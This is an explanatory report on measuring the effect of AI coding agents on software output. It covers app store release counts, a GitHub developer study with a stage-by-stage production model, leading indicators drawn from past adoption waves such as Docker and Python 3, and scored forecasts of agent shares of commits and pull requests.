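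Judge's second step assumes that faster developers publish more, but they may instead write software that they never publish. If the hotel company from the earlier examples replaces its cleaning rota spreadsheet with a small program, no public count changes. If it also cancels a subscription to a scheduling app, the market for published software shrinks slightly. Developers can also spend the time they save on features, tests and repairs for products they already sell, none of which appears in a count of new products.

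Searls offered himself as a counterexample. In about three hours at the computer, he had built a small project that would have taken weeks by hand and that he would otherwise never have started. This is some evidence that an agent can speed up a suitable task, but Judge's claim was about developers in general. Searls also thought that most programmers may not benefit, which is compatible with flat totals.

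Steam, Valve's shop for PC games, was a poor place to look for a surge in AI-made games. A commenter on LWN (2025), a Linux news site, noted that Steam had been full of shovelware since it stopped vetting games, well before the AI boom. Techdirt's *AI Could Create A Massive Problem For Valve’s Steam* puts releases at over 20,000 a year, so Judge's imagined 10,000 Tetris clones would equal about half a year's releases.

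### The surge that followed

Within a few months the counts were no longer flat. In *The shovelware cometh*, Santo (2026), who had found Judge's question compelling, cited a count showing that "Show HN" posts, which announce projects on the programmers' forum Hacker News, had more than doubled in a year. That could partly reflect a greater eagerness to advertise, so the app stores are better evidence.

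Two research firms track Apple's App Store, and their figures agree fairly well:

| Period | New apps, Appfigures | New apps, Sensor Tower |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 890,000 |
| 2020 | 491,000 | – |
| 2022 | 434,000 | About 420,000 |
| 2023 | 424,000 | – |
| 2024 | 448,000 | About 460,000 |
| 2025 | 557,000 | Nearly 600,000 |
| January to June 2026 | – | Almost 560,000 |

The Appfigures column comes from *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year*, which Appfigures published on 5 December 2025. If its 2025 figure covers releases up to that day, the same pace gives about 600,000 for the whole year, which matches Sensor Tower's figure. Sensor Tower's 2024 figure is calculated from its 2025 figure and the 30% growth it reported for that year.

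Sensor Tower counted 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier, according to The Information. TechEDT's *App store growth surges as AI tools fuel new wave* (2026) reports that Appfigures found a rise of 80% for the same quarter, or 60% for Apple's and Google's stores together. TechSpot (2026) reports almost 560,000 new apps for the first half of the year, which leaves about 324,000 for the second quarter, over a third more than in the first. At that pace, 2026 would easily beat the record from 2016.

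The timing suggests that AI agents caused much of the rise. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) advises treating Appfigures' data with great caution, but notes that the surge began around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Productivity, the category where one would expect people to list small tools they had made for themselves, also entered the top five for new releases.

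These counts refute Judge's third step for 2026, but they don't show that professional developers got faster. TechSpot reports that people with little or no coding experience are driving the surge. If 10,000 professionals each publish one app a year and 10,000 newcomers start doing the same, the count doubles without any professional speeding up. Judge could also have been right about the tools of early 2025 but wrong about later ones.

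People also did not download many more apps. According to TechSpot, App Store downloads rose 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first part of 2026. But total downloads are a poor measure of demand for new apps, because most downloads are of existing apps. If new apps made up 5% of downloads and their downloads doubled while nothing else changed, the total would rise by only 5%. Measuring demand for new apps requires tracking them separately, as Demirer and colleagues did.

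Steam's figures suggest that many of its new games attract few players. *Is building games faster really better?*, a post on the forum of the Godot game engine, found that the sharp rise in releases in 2024 and 2025 was mainly in what Valve calls limited games, which have not yet shown enough player interest to get all of Steam's features. Recent games have had less time to leave that category, which probably exaggerates the pattern.

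fragwyz, in *Three years of AI on Steam*, avoids this problem by comparing games launched in the same month. Games whose makers disclose AI use make up about 33% of launches. They reach 100 reviews, or roughly 3,000 sales, at about 55% of the rate of other games, and that ratio hasn't improved in two years. But PC Gamer's *Steam Week in Review* explains that Valve asks for disclosure only of AI content that players see or hear. A game with an AI-drawn logo counts, while one whose code came entirely from an agent does not. The comparison is therefore about AI art and music more than AI coding.

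### What Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured

Market totals can rise because developers work faster or because there are more of them. Demirer and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by following the same people before and after they adopted an AI tool. They linked more than 100,000 GitHub developers to evidence of AI use and compared each with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier but never visibly adopted any of the tools.

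For someone who first used Codex on 10 June 2025, for example, the researchers looked at developers who had opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and picked the one whose number of commits over the preceding eleven weeks was closest to the adopter's. They used each comparison developer only once. They then divided each person's weekly output by their own average for the eleven weeks. If the adopter went from 4 commits a week to 10 and the match went from 4 to 4.4, their ratios would be 2.5 and 1.1, and the estimated effect would be the difference, 140%.

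The main estimates cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption because people often experiment heavily with a new tool before their use settles. As a check, the researchers also included Docker in the table, a non-AI program that bundles software with everything it needs to run.

| Increase in weekly output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents | All three | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
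| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | About 1,630% | 183% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | About 290% | 68% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | About 180% | 23% |
| Pull requests opened | 11% | 65% | 72% | About 150% | 22% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | About 50% | 4% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | About 30% | 12% |

The gains shrink from about 180% for commits to 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Asynchronous agents are an exception to this decline. They have a larger effect on pull requests than on commits because opening pull requests is part of what they do. No separate release effect is reported for these agents, since they do not publish releases themselves.

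MIT Sloan summarises the middle result as 50% more projects. The measure is the number of different repositories a developer commits to in a week, not the number of new products, so fixing a typo in a friend's project adds one to the count.

The "all three" column sums effects measured in different groups of people. The autocomplete figures come from people who subscribed to Copilot in 2022, and the agent figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025. Nobody measured one group as it adopted the tools in succession, so the 180% is a reasonable summary only if the tools' effects add together.

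### A model of the shrinking gains

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of production in six stages: lines, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage after the first combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as choosing what to build, checking it and deciding whether it is ready. If AI multiplies the code but human effort at later stages stays the same, the gain shrinks at each later stage.

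How much extra code increases shipped software depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. Above one, a large enough supply of one input can make up for almost any shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the human work that follows it.

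If one stage's output grows by a factor *G*, the next stage's output grows by

*G*′ = [*θG*^*ρ* + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*.

Here *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, and *θ* measures how strongly a stage responds to a small increase in what it receives. The best fit to the autocomplete data is *σ* = 0.25 and *θ* = 0.75. That makes *ρ* = −3, and the formula becomes

*G*′ = [0.75 × *G*⁻³ + 0.25]^(−1/3).

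Autocomplete raised the number of changed lines by 228%, so *G* starts at 3.28. Then *G*⁻³ is 0.028, the bracket is 0.75 × 0.028 + 0.25 = 0.271, and *G*′ is 1.54, so the model predicts 54% more files. Putting 1.54 back into the formula gives 30% more commits, and each later stage is calculated the same way. The last column shows what would happen if AI supplied unlimited code and helped with nothing else.

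| Stage | Predicted for autocomplete | Measured | Predicted with unlimited code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines | 228% (starting value) | 228% | Unlimited |
| Files | 54% | 51% | 59% |
| Commits | 30% | 36% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 19% | 11% | 20% |
| Projects | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Releases | 9% | 10% | 9% |

Most of the loss happens at the first step. In this model, autocomplete had already delivered nearly all the extra releases that faster typing could produce. Larger gains have to come from tools that help at later stages.

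Agents seem to help with the steps after writing code. The effects of synchronous agents on files, commits and pull requests are much larger than the model predicts from extra code alone. Asynchronous agents raised commits by about as much as the model predicts, but raised pull requests by far more. If the calculation starts instead from the measured 65% rise in pull requests with synchronous agents, the model predicts 21% more releases, close to the measured 20%. A tool that speeds up reviewing or releasing could therefore raise output more than one that writes ten times as much code.

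The model is a useful way to think about the results, but its numbers are rough. It fits two parameters to five measurements and assumes both parameters are the same at every stage. It also holds human effort fixed, although a developer who saves three hours of typing could spend that time reviewing code. Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive and don't claim to have found the true production process.

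### Testing the design

People may adopt a tool because they are about to get busy. Ana might subscribe to an agent the week she starts a big project, and her commits would rise even if the agent were useless. Demirer and colleagues give several kinds of evidence against this explanation. Adopters and their matches followed parallel paths in the weeks before adoption. The 36% estimate for autocomplete is in the same range as the gains of roughly 26% found in earlier randomised experiments. Among people who took up Claude Code within three weeks of its launch, the effect settled and then rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out, which a burst of enthusiasm at adoption wouldn't explain.

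The researchers also ran the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits rose briefly after users subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid plan, but there was no clear long-run effect. Docker is the better check for agents, because the researchers detected its users the same way as Claude Code's, from a file that appears in a repository. Docker users made 23% more commits in the long run. Even if that entire increase came from people adopting tools at busy times, 86 percentage points of the 109% effect of synchronous agents would remain.

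The evidence that AI raised releases is far weaker than the evidence that it raised commits. Docker users shipped 12% more releases, compared with 20% for users of synchronous agents and 10% for users of autocomplete. Subtracting the Docker figure leaves 8 percentage points for agents and nothing for autocomplete. This subtraction probably understates AI's effect, since Docker is designed to make software easier to ship and may well have raised releases itself. The weak autocomplete result still matters because the model's parameters are set from the autocomplete figures. The release effect also varied widely between tools. It was 29% for Claude Code and about zero for the work that Codex users committed themselves.

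The averages give every developer equal weight, so they overstate the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise only 11%. In the study, synchronous agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and 62% among the most active quarter. When the researchers estimated effects in numbers of commits instead, the busiest tenth gained 12%. The tenth with the most releases before adoption had no detectable gain. Busy developers produce much of the software that other people use, so the 30% is not a forecast for total releases.

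The release measure can both overstate and understate what a developer ships. For each week, it counts the projects a developer has worked on in the past twelve weeks that published at least one release. If Ana uses an agent to fix a small bug in a popular library, she gets credit for that library's releases over the next three months, whoever made them. But a project that ships five versions in a week counts only once. The analysis also leaves out developers with no release in the eleven weeks before adoption, so it excludes anyone whom AI helped to ship for the first time. These people may be driving the growth of the App Store.

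Commit counts may also exaggerate how much of the gain disappears between commits and releases, because agents may split the same work into more commits. Demirer and colleagues reply that commits did not get smaller after adoption, which makes splitting unlikely. However, agents also write longer code, so a commit of the same length could contain less work than before.

The study measures only public projects. GitHub's internal records for November 2025 showed that the study's method identified 24.2% of the people who used GitHub's asynchronous agent. Those people did 72.9% of their agent work in public, so the study covers most of it. The other three-quarters of users worked with the agent only in private repositories. Many of them probably write software for an employer, where colleagues review the work and a manager decides when to release it. The data can't show whether the gains shrink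 more or less in those conditions.

### More apps, similar use

Demirer and colleagues then tracked new software in four marketplaces, using snapshots up to May 2026. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month between 2023 and early 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026. Google Play recovered from about 42,000 new apps a month to 60,000, though Google removes so many apps that these figures are hard to interpret. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, but that growth began in 2024, before agents. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, showed no acceleration.

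For three of the marketplaces, they added up the use that each month's new products attracted in their first three months. They counted installations for Google and Chrome, and ratings for Apple, which doesn't publish downloads. Total use of new products was roughly stable for Apple and Google and continued to fall for Chrome. This result covers only new products, so it doesn't rule out an increase in overall app use.

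A larger share of new products also attracted few users. On the App Store, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. On the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the extra apps have no users, and that the evidence rules out a benefit from people finding apps that suit them better.

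That conclusion seems too strong. The share of App Store releases that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps rose by 84%, as Sensor Tower found for early 2026, the number that reached ten ratings still rose by about 23%. Some people may also have found an app that fits their needs better than a popular one. An app that twelve violin teachers use every day is useful to them but hardly changes the total, because a few hits account for so many ratings.

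Demirer and colleagues offer two explanations for why use stayed flat and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. The new apps may be worse, because their makers skip the testing and polishing that AI does little to speed up. Or they may be just as good but compete for the same limited attention, since people search for apps no more often than before. The researchers also acknowledge that people may need more time to discover the new apps, and that ratings and downloads are imperfect measures of value.

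### The series closest to value

Among the public data series, continued use of new software comes closest to measuring the value delivered. A release shows that somebody thought the software was ready, and an installation shows that somebody else wanted to try it, but neither shows that the software was good. If a thousand people install an app and delete it the same evening, the installation count is the same as if they had kept it for years.

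The Chrome Web Store publishes the number of people who currently have an extension, which is a better measure because it falls when people remove the extension. Demirer and colleagues needed to make the three marketplaces comparable, so they used the highest value each extension had reached, which discards the information about removals. A researcher could instead count the extensions launched each month that still have at least 100 users a year later. If AI helps people make software that others want, that count should rise, even if thousands of abandoned extensions also appear. The researcher would have to exclude extensions that companies install on their employees' computers, and the measure could not give early warning because it takes a year to collect.

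Studies could measure both the number of surviving products and the total number of people using them. Many small tools with loyal users would raise the number of products but barely change the number of users, while one hit would add many users but only one product. Neither measure would capture improvements to software that people already use. The closest evidence for those improvements is in companies' own records of customer retention, reported faults and feature use.

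Much of the most valuable software is never listed in an app store. If a hotel company uses an agent to build a better booking system, its guests benefit, but there is no public release or download to count. Even when a software company doubles its pull requests, its records end at the merge, so they can't show whether customers noticed.

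## Leading indicators and past adoption waves

The measures that most closely reflect the value of software are available later than others. Counting the apps that still have users after a year means waiting a year, while data on commits and downloads are available within days. Forecasters therefore want to use the fast measures to predict the slow ones, which works only if the fast measures are leading indicators.

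### The test

A leading indicator has to move before the outcome does, improve on forecasts made from the outcome's past values alone, and keep the same relation to the outcome over time.

A test associated with the economist Clive Granger checks whether a signal helps predict an outcome. It forecasts the outcome for each quarter twice, once from the outcome's past values and once from those values plus the signal, and compares the average errors. Both forecasts use only data that existed before that quarter, which makes the test out-of-sample. This is a better check than plotting the two series together, because adoption series mostly rise and any two rising series look related.

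Suppose a quarterly survey measures the percentage of developers who use agents every day, and the signal is the number of new installations. The plain forecast assumes that the percentage changes each quarter by the same amount as in the previous quarter. In the two quarters before the table begins, the percentage was 24% and then 26%.

| Quarter | Survey result | Forecast from the survey's past | Error | Forecast that adds the signal | Error |
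|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 28% | 2 | 29% | 1 |
| 2 | 38% | 34% | 4 | 37% | 1 |
| 3 | 42% | 46% | 4 | 43% | 1 |
| 4 | 45% | 46% | 1 | 50% | 5 |

The signal reduces the average error from 2.75 points to 2, but it failed badly in the last quarter. If the vendor had started publishing its program in a way that counts each installation twice, as OpenAI did with Codex on npm, the signal will keep failing until someone corrects the count.

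Google Flu Trends met the second condition for a while, since adding it to the CDC's old reports cut the error by a quarter. But it estimated how much flu there was that week, not how much there would be later, which makes it a coincident measure. Such measures are useful because they are available sooner than official figures. Most platform data on AI use are also coincident measures. For example, a commit signed by an agent shows that somebody has already used one.

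GitHub stars and searches often rise before adoption does, but they measure attention, which has no fixed relation to later use. AutoGPT collected a very large number of stars in spring 2023, but the agents developers adopted two years later were different products.

General activity has a similar weakness. GitHub's *Q1 2026 Innovation Graph update* (2026) ranks quarters since 2020 by growth in the pushes and pull requests that developers send to public projects in other economies. The 16% rise in early 2026 ranks second. The largest rise, 21%, came in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home, two years before Copilot's launch. A jump in this measure is therefore not reliable evidence of new tools.

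Two problems make the test hard to run on AI coding tools. First, GitHub recalculated its push totals for 2024 and 2025, so an analyst who tests a forecasting rule on today's figures is using information that nobody had at the time. Second, Stack Overflow's survey provides only one figure for AI use each year from 2023 to 2026, and the question changed in 2026. Four data points can't show whether a signal improves forecasts, however often the signal itself is updated.

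### Five earlier waves

The dates below show the order of events in five earlier changes in software practice. They don't show how much the signal would have reduced a forecaster's errors.

| Wave | Platform signal | Other evidence | Order of events | How the signal could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous integration | Configuration files in repositories | Build records | Same time | Files for one service vanish when projects change supplier |
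| Docker | Dockerfiles, image downloads | Surveys of what companies run | Files probably first, by an unknown interval | Test servers inflate downloads |
| TypeScript | Language rankings on GitHub | Stack Overflow's survey | Survey growth years before first place | TIOBE still ranked it 48th in April 2024 |
| Python 3 | Libraries that support it | Survey of Python developers | Library support first | The release date came almost a decade too early |
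| Copilot autocomplete | AI marks in commits | Surveys, classifiers | Use first, marks much later or never | Near-zero marks looked like near-zero use |

Continuous integration is the easiest wave to count, because a project that uses it normally keeps the instructions in a file. The file appears at about the time of adoption, so it is a coincident measure. Travis CI, which launched in 2011, was the first service many open-source projects used. GitHub released its own service, Actions, to everyone in November 2019, and a year later Travis restricted free builds for open-source projects. Anyone tracking only Travis files would have seen an apparent decline in continuous integration from about then, although projects were mostly moving their tests to another service. Projects are now making a similar move from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md for their coding agent instructions.

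Developers' adoption of Docker, which became public in March 2013, should precede its use on company servers, because developers first have to write a Dockerfile, the list of steps for packaging a program. The interval may be a day at a start-up and two years at a bank, and many Dockerfiles are never used beyond a developer's laptop. Adoption was also a poor predictor of the vendor's commercial success. In November 2019, when Docker was a standard tool, the company behind it sold its enterprise business to another firm.

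GitHub's language ranking was a late indicator of the shift to TypeScript, a version of JavaScript that catches more errors before a program runs. Microsoft released TypeScript in October 2012, and the share of Stack Overflow survey respondents who used it rose from about 17% in 2018 to about 39% in 2023. GitHub announced that it had passed Python and JavaScript in August 2025 and called this the most significant language shift in over a decade. When a language takes first place depends as much on its rivals' positions as on its own growth, so the number of TypeScript contributors is a better series to watch than the ranking.

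Python 3 came out in December 2008 and could not run much existing Python 2 code. Programmers could hardly switch until the libraries they needed supported the new version, so the share of popular libraries that supported it was bound to rise before general use did. Volunteers published a list tracking which ones did. In the survey that JetBrains runs with the Python Software Foundation, 75% of respondents mainly used Python 3 in 2017 and 90% in 2019. Python's maintainers had planned to stop supporting Python 2 in 2015 but postponed this to 2020, so even they misjudged how fast programmers would switch. Download counts would have lagged behind actual use, because old servers keep reinstalling old versions for years, as they do with scikit-learn.

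Of the five, Python 3 has the clearest reason for a leading indicator, because one group had to act before another could. Analysts could look for a similar bottleneck with agents. A company has to let staff use an agent on private code, pay for it and give it access to test servers before the agent can do much work there. Records of those decisions would probably show a change before the company's commits do, but they are in vendors' sales data, not on GitHub.

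Platform data missed the wave of AI autocomplete adoption. In 2023, about a year after Copilot's launch, 44% of respondents to Stack Overflow's survey used some AI tool. But *A Year of AI Disclosure in Critical Packages* (2026), which scanned the most-depended-on projects, found marks of AI use on under 0.5% of commits as late as August 2025. A forecaster relying on these marks would have detected the first wave of AI coding years late, and might have dated the start of AI use to 2025.

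### False alarms and forgotten tools

These five are a selected sample, because people remember technologies that succeeded. CoffeeScript, another language that compiles to JavaScript, looked at least as promising as TypeScript in its early years. The popular web framework Ruby on Rails included it by default from 2011, but most CoffeeScript users later left the language. Researchers who start from today's standard tools and look back for early signals will leave out CoffeeScript and conclude that early growth reliably predicts lasting adoption.

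Suppose that 10 of 200 new tools eventually become standard. Nine of those 10 surged on GitHub in their first year, but so did 36 of the 190 that faded. An early surge would have identified 90% of the tools that succeeded, but only 9 of the 45 tools that surged, or 20%, went on to succeed. That is four times the success rate of a tool picked at random, but most tools that surge still fade.

Several indicators have been misleading in the current wave. Claude Code's npm downloads fell by more than a third in April 2026, at least partly because Anthropic changed how people install it, and Codex's downloads rose fifteenfold in one week without a matching rise in users. In a newer example, the December edition of Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) reports that GitHub's Copilot agent opened 170 public pull requests in the latest week, down 99% in four weeks, and Google's agent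 Jules opened nine, down almost 100%.

Amplifying treats the Copilot decline as real because it counts activity from Copilot's own account instead of estimating it. But that count would miss any activity under a different account. Customers of two rival companies are unlikely to have abandoned both products in the same month, so it is much more likely that the signals used to identify the agents changed, or that GitHub's search did. Amplifying's Codex data had this problem in November 2025, when an old signal disappeared and the agent briefly seemed to have vanished.

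### Why early data don't fix the ceiling

Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again as it approaches a ceiling. The simplest version is the logistic curve, in which people adopt partly because others have. If *s* is the share that has adopted and *L* is the ceiling, growth at any moment is

d*s*/d*t* = *ks*(1 − *s*/*L*),

where *k* sets the speed. While *s* is small compared with *L*, the part in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential whatever the ceiling is. The information about *L* appears only once growth starts to slow, which is late in the process.

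For example, the agent share of pull requests on GitHub can be taken as 17% in March 2026 and 40% in September. On a logistic curve, the odds of having adopted, *f*/(1 − *f*), multiply by the same factor in each period of equal length, where *f* is the share divided by the ceiling.

If the ceiling is 100%, the odds rose from 0.17/0.83 = 0.205 in March to 0.40/0.60 = 0.667 in September, a factor of 3.25. If they rise by the same factor over the next six months, they will reach 2.17 in March 2027, which is a share of 2.17/3.17, or 68%.

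With a ceiling of 50%, March's 17% is 34% of the ceiling and September's 40% is 80% of it. The odds rose from 0.515 to 4, a factor of 7.8. If they grew by the same factor over the next six months, they would reach 31, which is 97% of the ceiling, or a share of 48%.

| Ceiling | June 2026 | December 2026 | March 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27% | 55% | 68% |
| 80% | 27% | 53% | 63% |
| 50% | 29% | 46% | 48% |

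All three curves pass exactly through the two published figures. A figure for June 2026 would hardly have helped to choose between them, since the curves differ by about two points in that month. December's figure should be far more informative if GitHub publishes it using the same definition.

The ceiling depends on what GitHub counts. In the December sample, bots that update dependencies opened 7.4% of public pull requests, so agents could reach at most about 93% if the bots' share stays the same. Detection matters more, because if GitHub can recognise only 60% of agents' drafts, the measured share would stop at 60% even if agents drafted everything.

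A logistic curve may also be the wrong shape, because its growth rate *k* is constant and the product can improve during adoption. According to EconoTimes, GitHub said that activity picked up around June as models, agent tools and cloud execution improved. Autocomplete was heading for one ceiling when agents arrived and started a different curve, and a new generation of agents could do the same.

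The range of projections is much wider when the starting share is lower. In the critical packages, the marked share rose from 0.48% to 5.32% in the eleven months to July 2026. If it followed the same kind of curve for another eleven months, it would reach about 40% with a ceiling of 100%, but 9.6% with a ceiling of 10%. Both ceilings fit the two observed shares, and a 10% ceiling is not unreasonable for a measure that depends on people leaving the signature switched on.

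Public pull requests may already show such a limit. Amplifying's August 2026 edition found agent marks on 21% of 600 recent pull requests, its early November edition on 21% of 1,805, and its December edition on 17.8% of 1,990. GitHub's own share was rising steeply for at least part of that time.

But these samples cover very short periods. Claude Code marked about 1.9 million public pull requests in the latest week, roughly 17.5% of the total, which implies nearly 11 million public pull requests a week, or about 1,100 a minute. A sample of 1,990, taken in two batches, therefore covers around two minutes, and the result depends on who was awake and which scripts were running. The flat line is weak evidence of a ceiling, and a count over whole weeks would be much better.

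### Scoring the forecasts

#### Daigle's 14 billion commits

In April 2026, Kyle Daigle of GitHub put commits at 275 million a week. Daring Fireball quotes his projection of 14 billion for the year if growth stayed linear, which he did not expect. At 275 million a week, the total for 52 weeks is 14.3 billion, so "linear" here means a constant weekly number.

Campbell reported that monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. If the monthly number never fell during or after that period, there were at least 5.6 billion commits from April to July and at least 11.6 billion from August to November. That is at least 17.2 billion without counting January to March. GitHub's wider definition, which gives 7.38 billion commits for September alone, would put the total far higher.

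The 14 billion figure was therefore much too low as a point forecast. Daigle's conditional statement was still fine, because he correctly said the condition would fail. Many people who repeated the number left out the condition.

The fourteenfold growth in the headlines can't be evaluated because its baseline counted only public pushes. A total of 14 billion commits would have been growth of about 9% over the 12.9 billion that Rojas gives for the year to September 2025.

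GitHub's engineers had to answer a similar question to plan capacity. In October 2025 they planned for ten times their existing capacity, and by April 2026 the target was thirty times, according to *ninety million pull requests* (2026), a blogger's reading of a post by GitHub's chief technology officer. In the post, GitHub attributed the increase to agents, whose use had accelerated since December. Tom's Hardware reports that the company added 4 million processor cores during 2026. The target has no stated date, so its accuracy can't be judged. But the engineers had complete access to the data and still tripled their estimate within six months, which suggests that the series was of little help in predicting the growth.

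#### SemiAnalysis and the 20% share

O'Laughlin, Ontiveros and Nanos (2026) put Claude Code's share of public GitHub commits at 4% and expected it to reach "20%+ of all daily commits by the end of 2026". SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, published their article, *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*, on 5 February 2026.

The starting figure covers public commits, but the forecast covers "all" commits. Taken literally, that includes private projects, where only GitHub could check the forecast. O'Laughlin and colleagues probably meant public commits throughout, and there is enough data on those to score the forecast roughly.

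Conffab gives a total of 57.8 million public commits for a week in March. Public commits have almost certainly grown since, so dividing later counts by March's total overstates the share, which favours the forecast.

| Period in 2026 | Claude-marked public commits a week | Share of March's total |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-March, Conffab | 2.6 million | 4.5% |
| Late July, *The AI coding tool index* | 4.1 million | 7.1% |
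| Early November, Amplifying | 3.2 million | 5.5% |
| Late November, Amplifying | 3.8 million | 6.6% |
| Late August to early November, implied by Amplifying's running totals | 7.7 million | 13% |

The counts disagree. *The AI coding tool index* (2026) uses GitHub's search, which returned totals 13% apart for the same query run twice within seconds. Its estimate of 9.4 million commits for the whole of July also seems inconsistent with the 4.1 million in that month's last week. The last row is Amplifying's November total minus its August total, and is twice the weekly number that Amplifying gives for the same tool.

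Even so, none of the counts comes close to 20%. Reaching 20% would have taken 11.6 million marked commits a week at March's total, and more if the total has grown. With less than four weeks left, the forecast will almost certainly be wrong on this measure.

SemiAnalysis estimated Claude Code's share at 4%, double that of a month before. If the share had kept doubling every month, it would have passed 20% in mid-April, so a forecast of 20% by December allowed for considerable slowing. By mid-March, however, the share had reached only 4.5%, whereas monthly doubling would have taken it to almost 10%.

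The forecast should be compared with the share of marked commits, because the 4% it started from was presumably a count of marks too. This holds even if Claude Code leaves many commits unmarked, although 6.6% would correspond to a true share of about 20% if it marked only a third of them. The forecast should also be judged on commits alone, since almost any forecast can be made to look right by choosing the unit afterwards. It looks nearly right for pull requests, as Claude Code marked 20.7% of the public ones that Amplifying sampled in early November.

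#### When agents outnumber people

In mid-2026, aiworld.eu (2026) wrote that at the current pace agents would open more pull requests than people within a year, but added that this seemed unrealistic. It is too early to check this forecast. The agent share it measured in critical open-source projects rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. If that growth follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, the share passes 50% around February 2027, but if the ceiling is below 50%, it never gets there. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the ceiling, and seven months of data provide almost no information about where that is.

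### What AI forecasters weigh against platform data

Investors use these series to predict revenue. O'Laughlin and colleagues led with Claude Code's commits when they argued that Anthropic's sales would grow exceptionally fast in 2026. They also cited Stack Overflow's finding that only 31% of developers used agents, which they took to mean that adoption was still early, and METR's estimate that the length of task AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. But they expected the supply of computing power to limit Anthropic's growth.

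Their revenue forecast was much more accurate than their commit forecast. Amplifying puts Claude Code's annualised revenue at over $2.5 billion in February, and 虎嗅网 reported $14 billion for June, more than five times as much. By the estimates above, marked public commits rose by about half between March and late July. Most of the paid use was probably in private code, which the public count excludes.

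It is unclear whether the commit data helped. Anthropic's revenue was already growing very fast, so a forecast from past revenue alone might have done as well. The two-forecast test could settle this, but it needs many months of revenue figures that the company has not published.

Forecasters look at AI laboratories' own code to judge whether AI will speed up AI research. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would soon write over 90% of all code. According to Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, as summarised by Amplifying, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's own code contributions in September 2026. The prediction came true for one of the world's heaviest users about a year and a half after he made it. It was too early for developers in general, since JetBrains' respondents estimated that agents wrote 47% of code in mid-2026.

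The same filing reports that daily code volume per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average. A forecaster who put that number directly into a model of research progress would be treating lines of code as research results. Demirer and colleagues found that large gains in lines of code shrink to small gains in releases, so forecasters need to estimate how much of the gain remains after each later stage. They would also need to know how much of a laboratory's research is writing code and how much is waiting for experiments to run, which repository data don't include.

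AI's share of code can also approach 100% without AI replacing anyone's work. Daring Fireball argued that people may write about as much code as before while AI adds software that nobody would otherwise have written. If people keep writing 100 lines while AI goes from 100 to 900, AI's share rises from 50% to 90%. Forecasts about programmers' jobs therefore need the amount of code people write as well as AI's share, along with data on hiring and hours.
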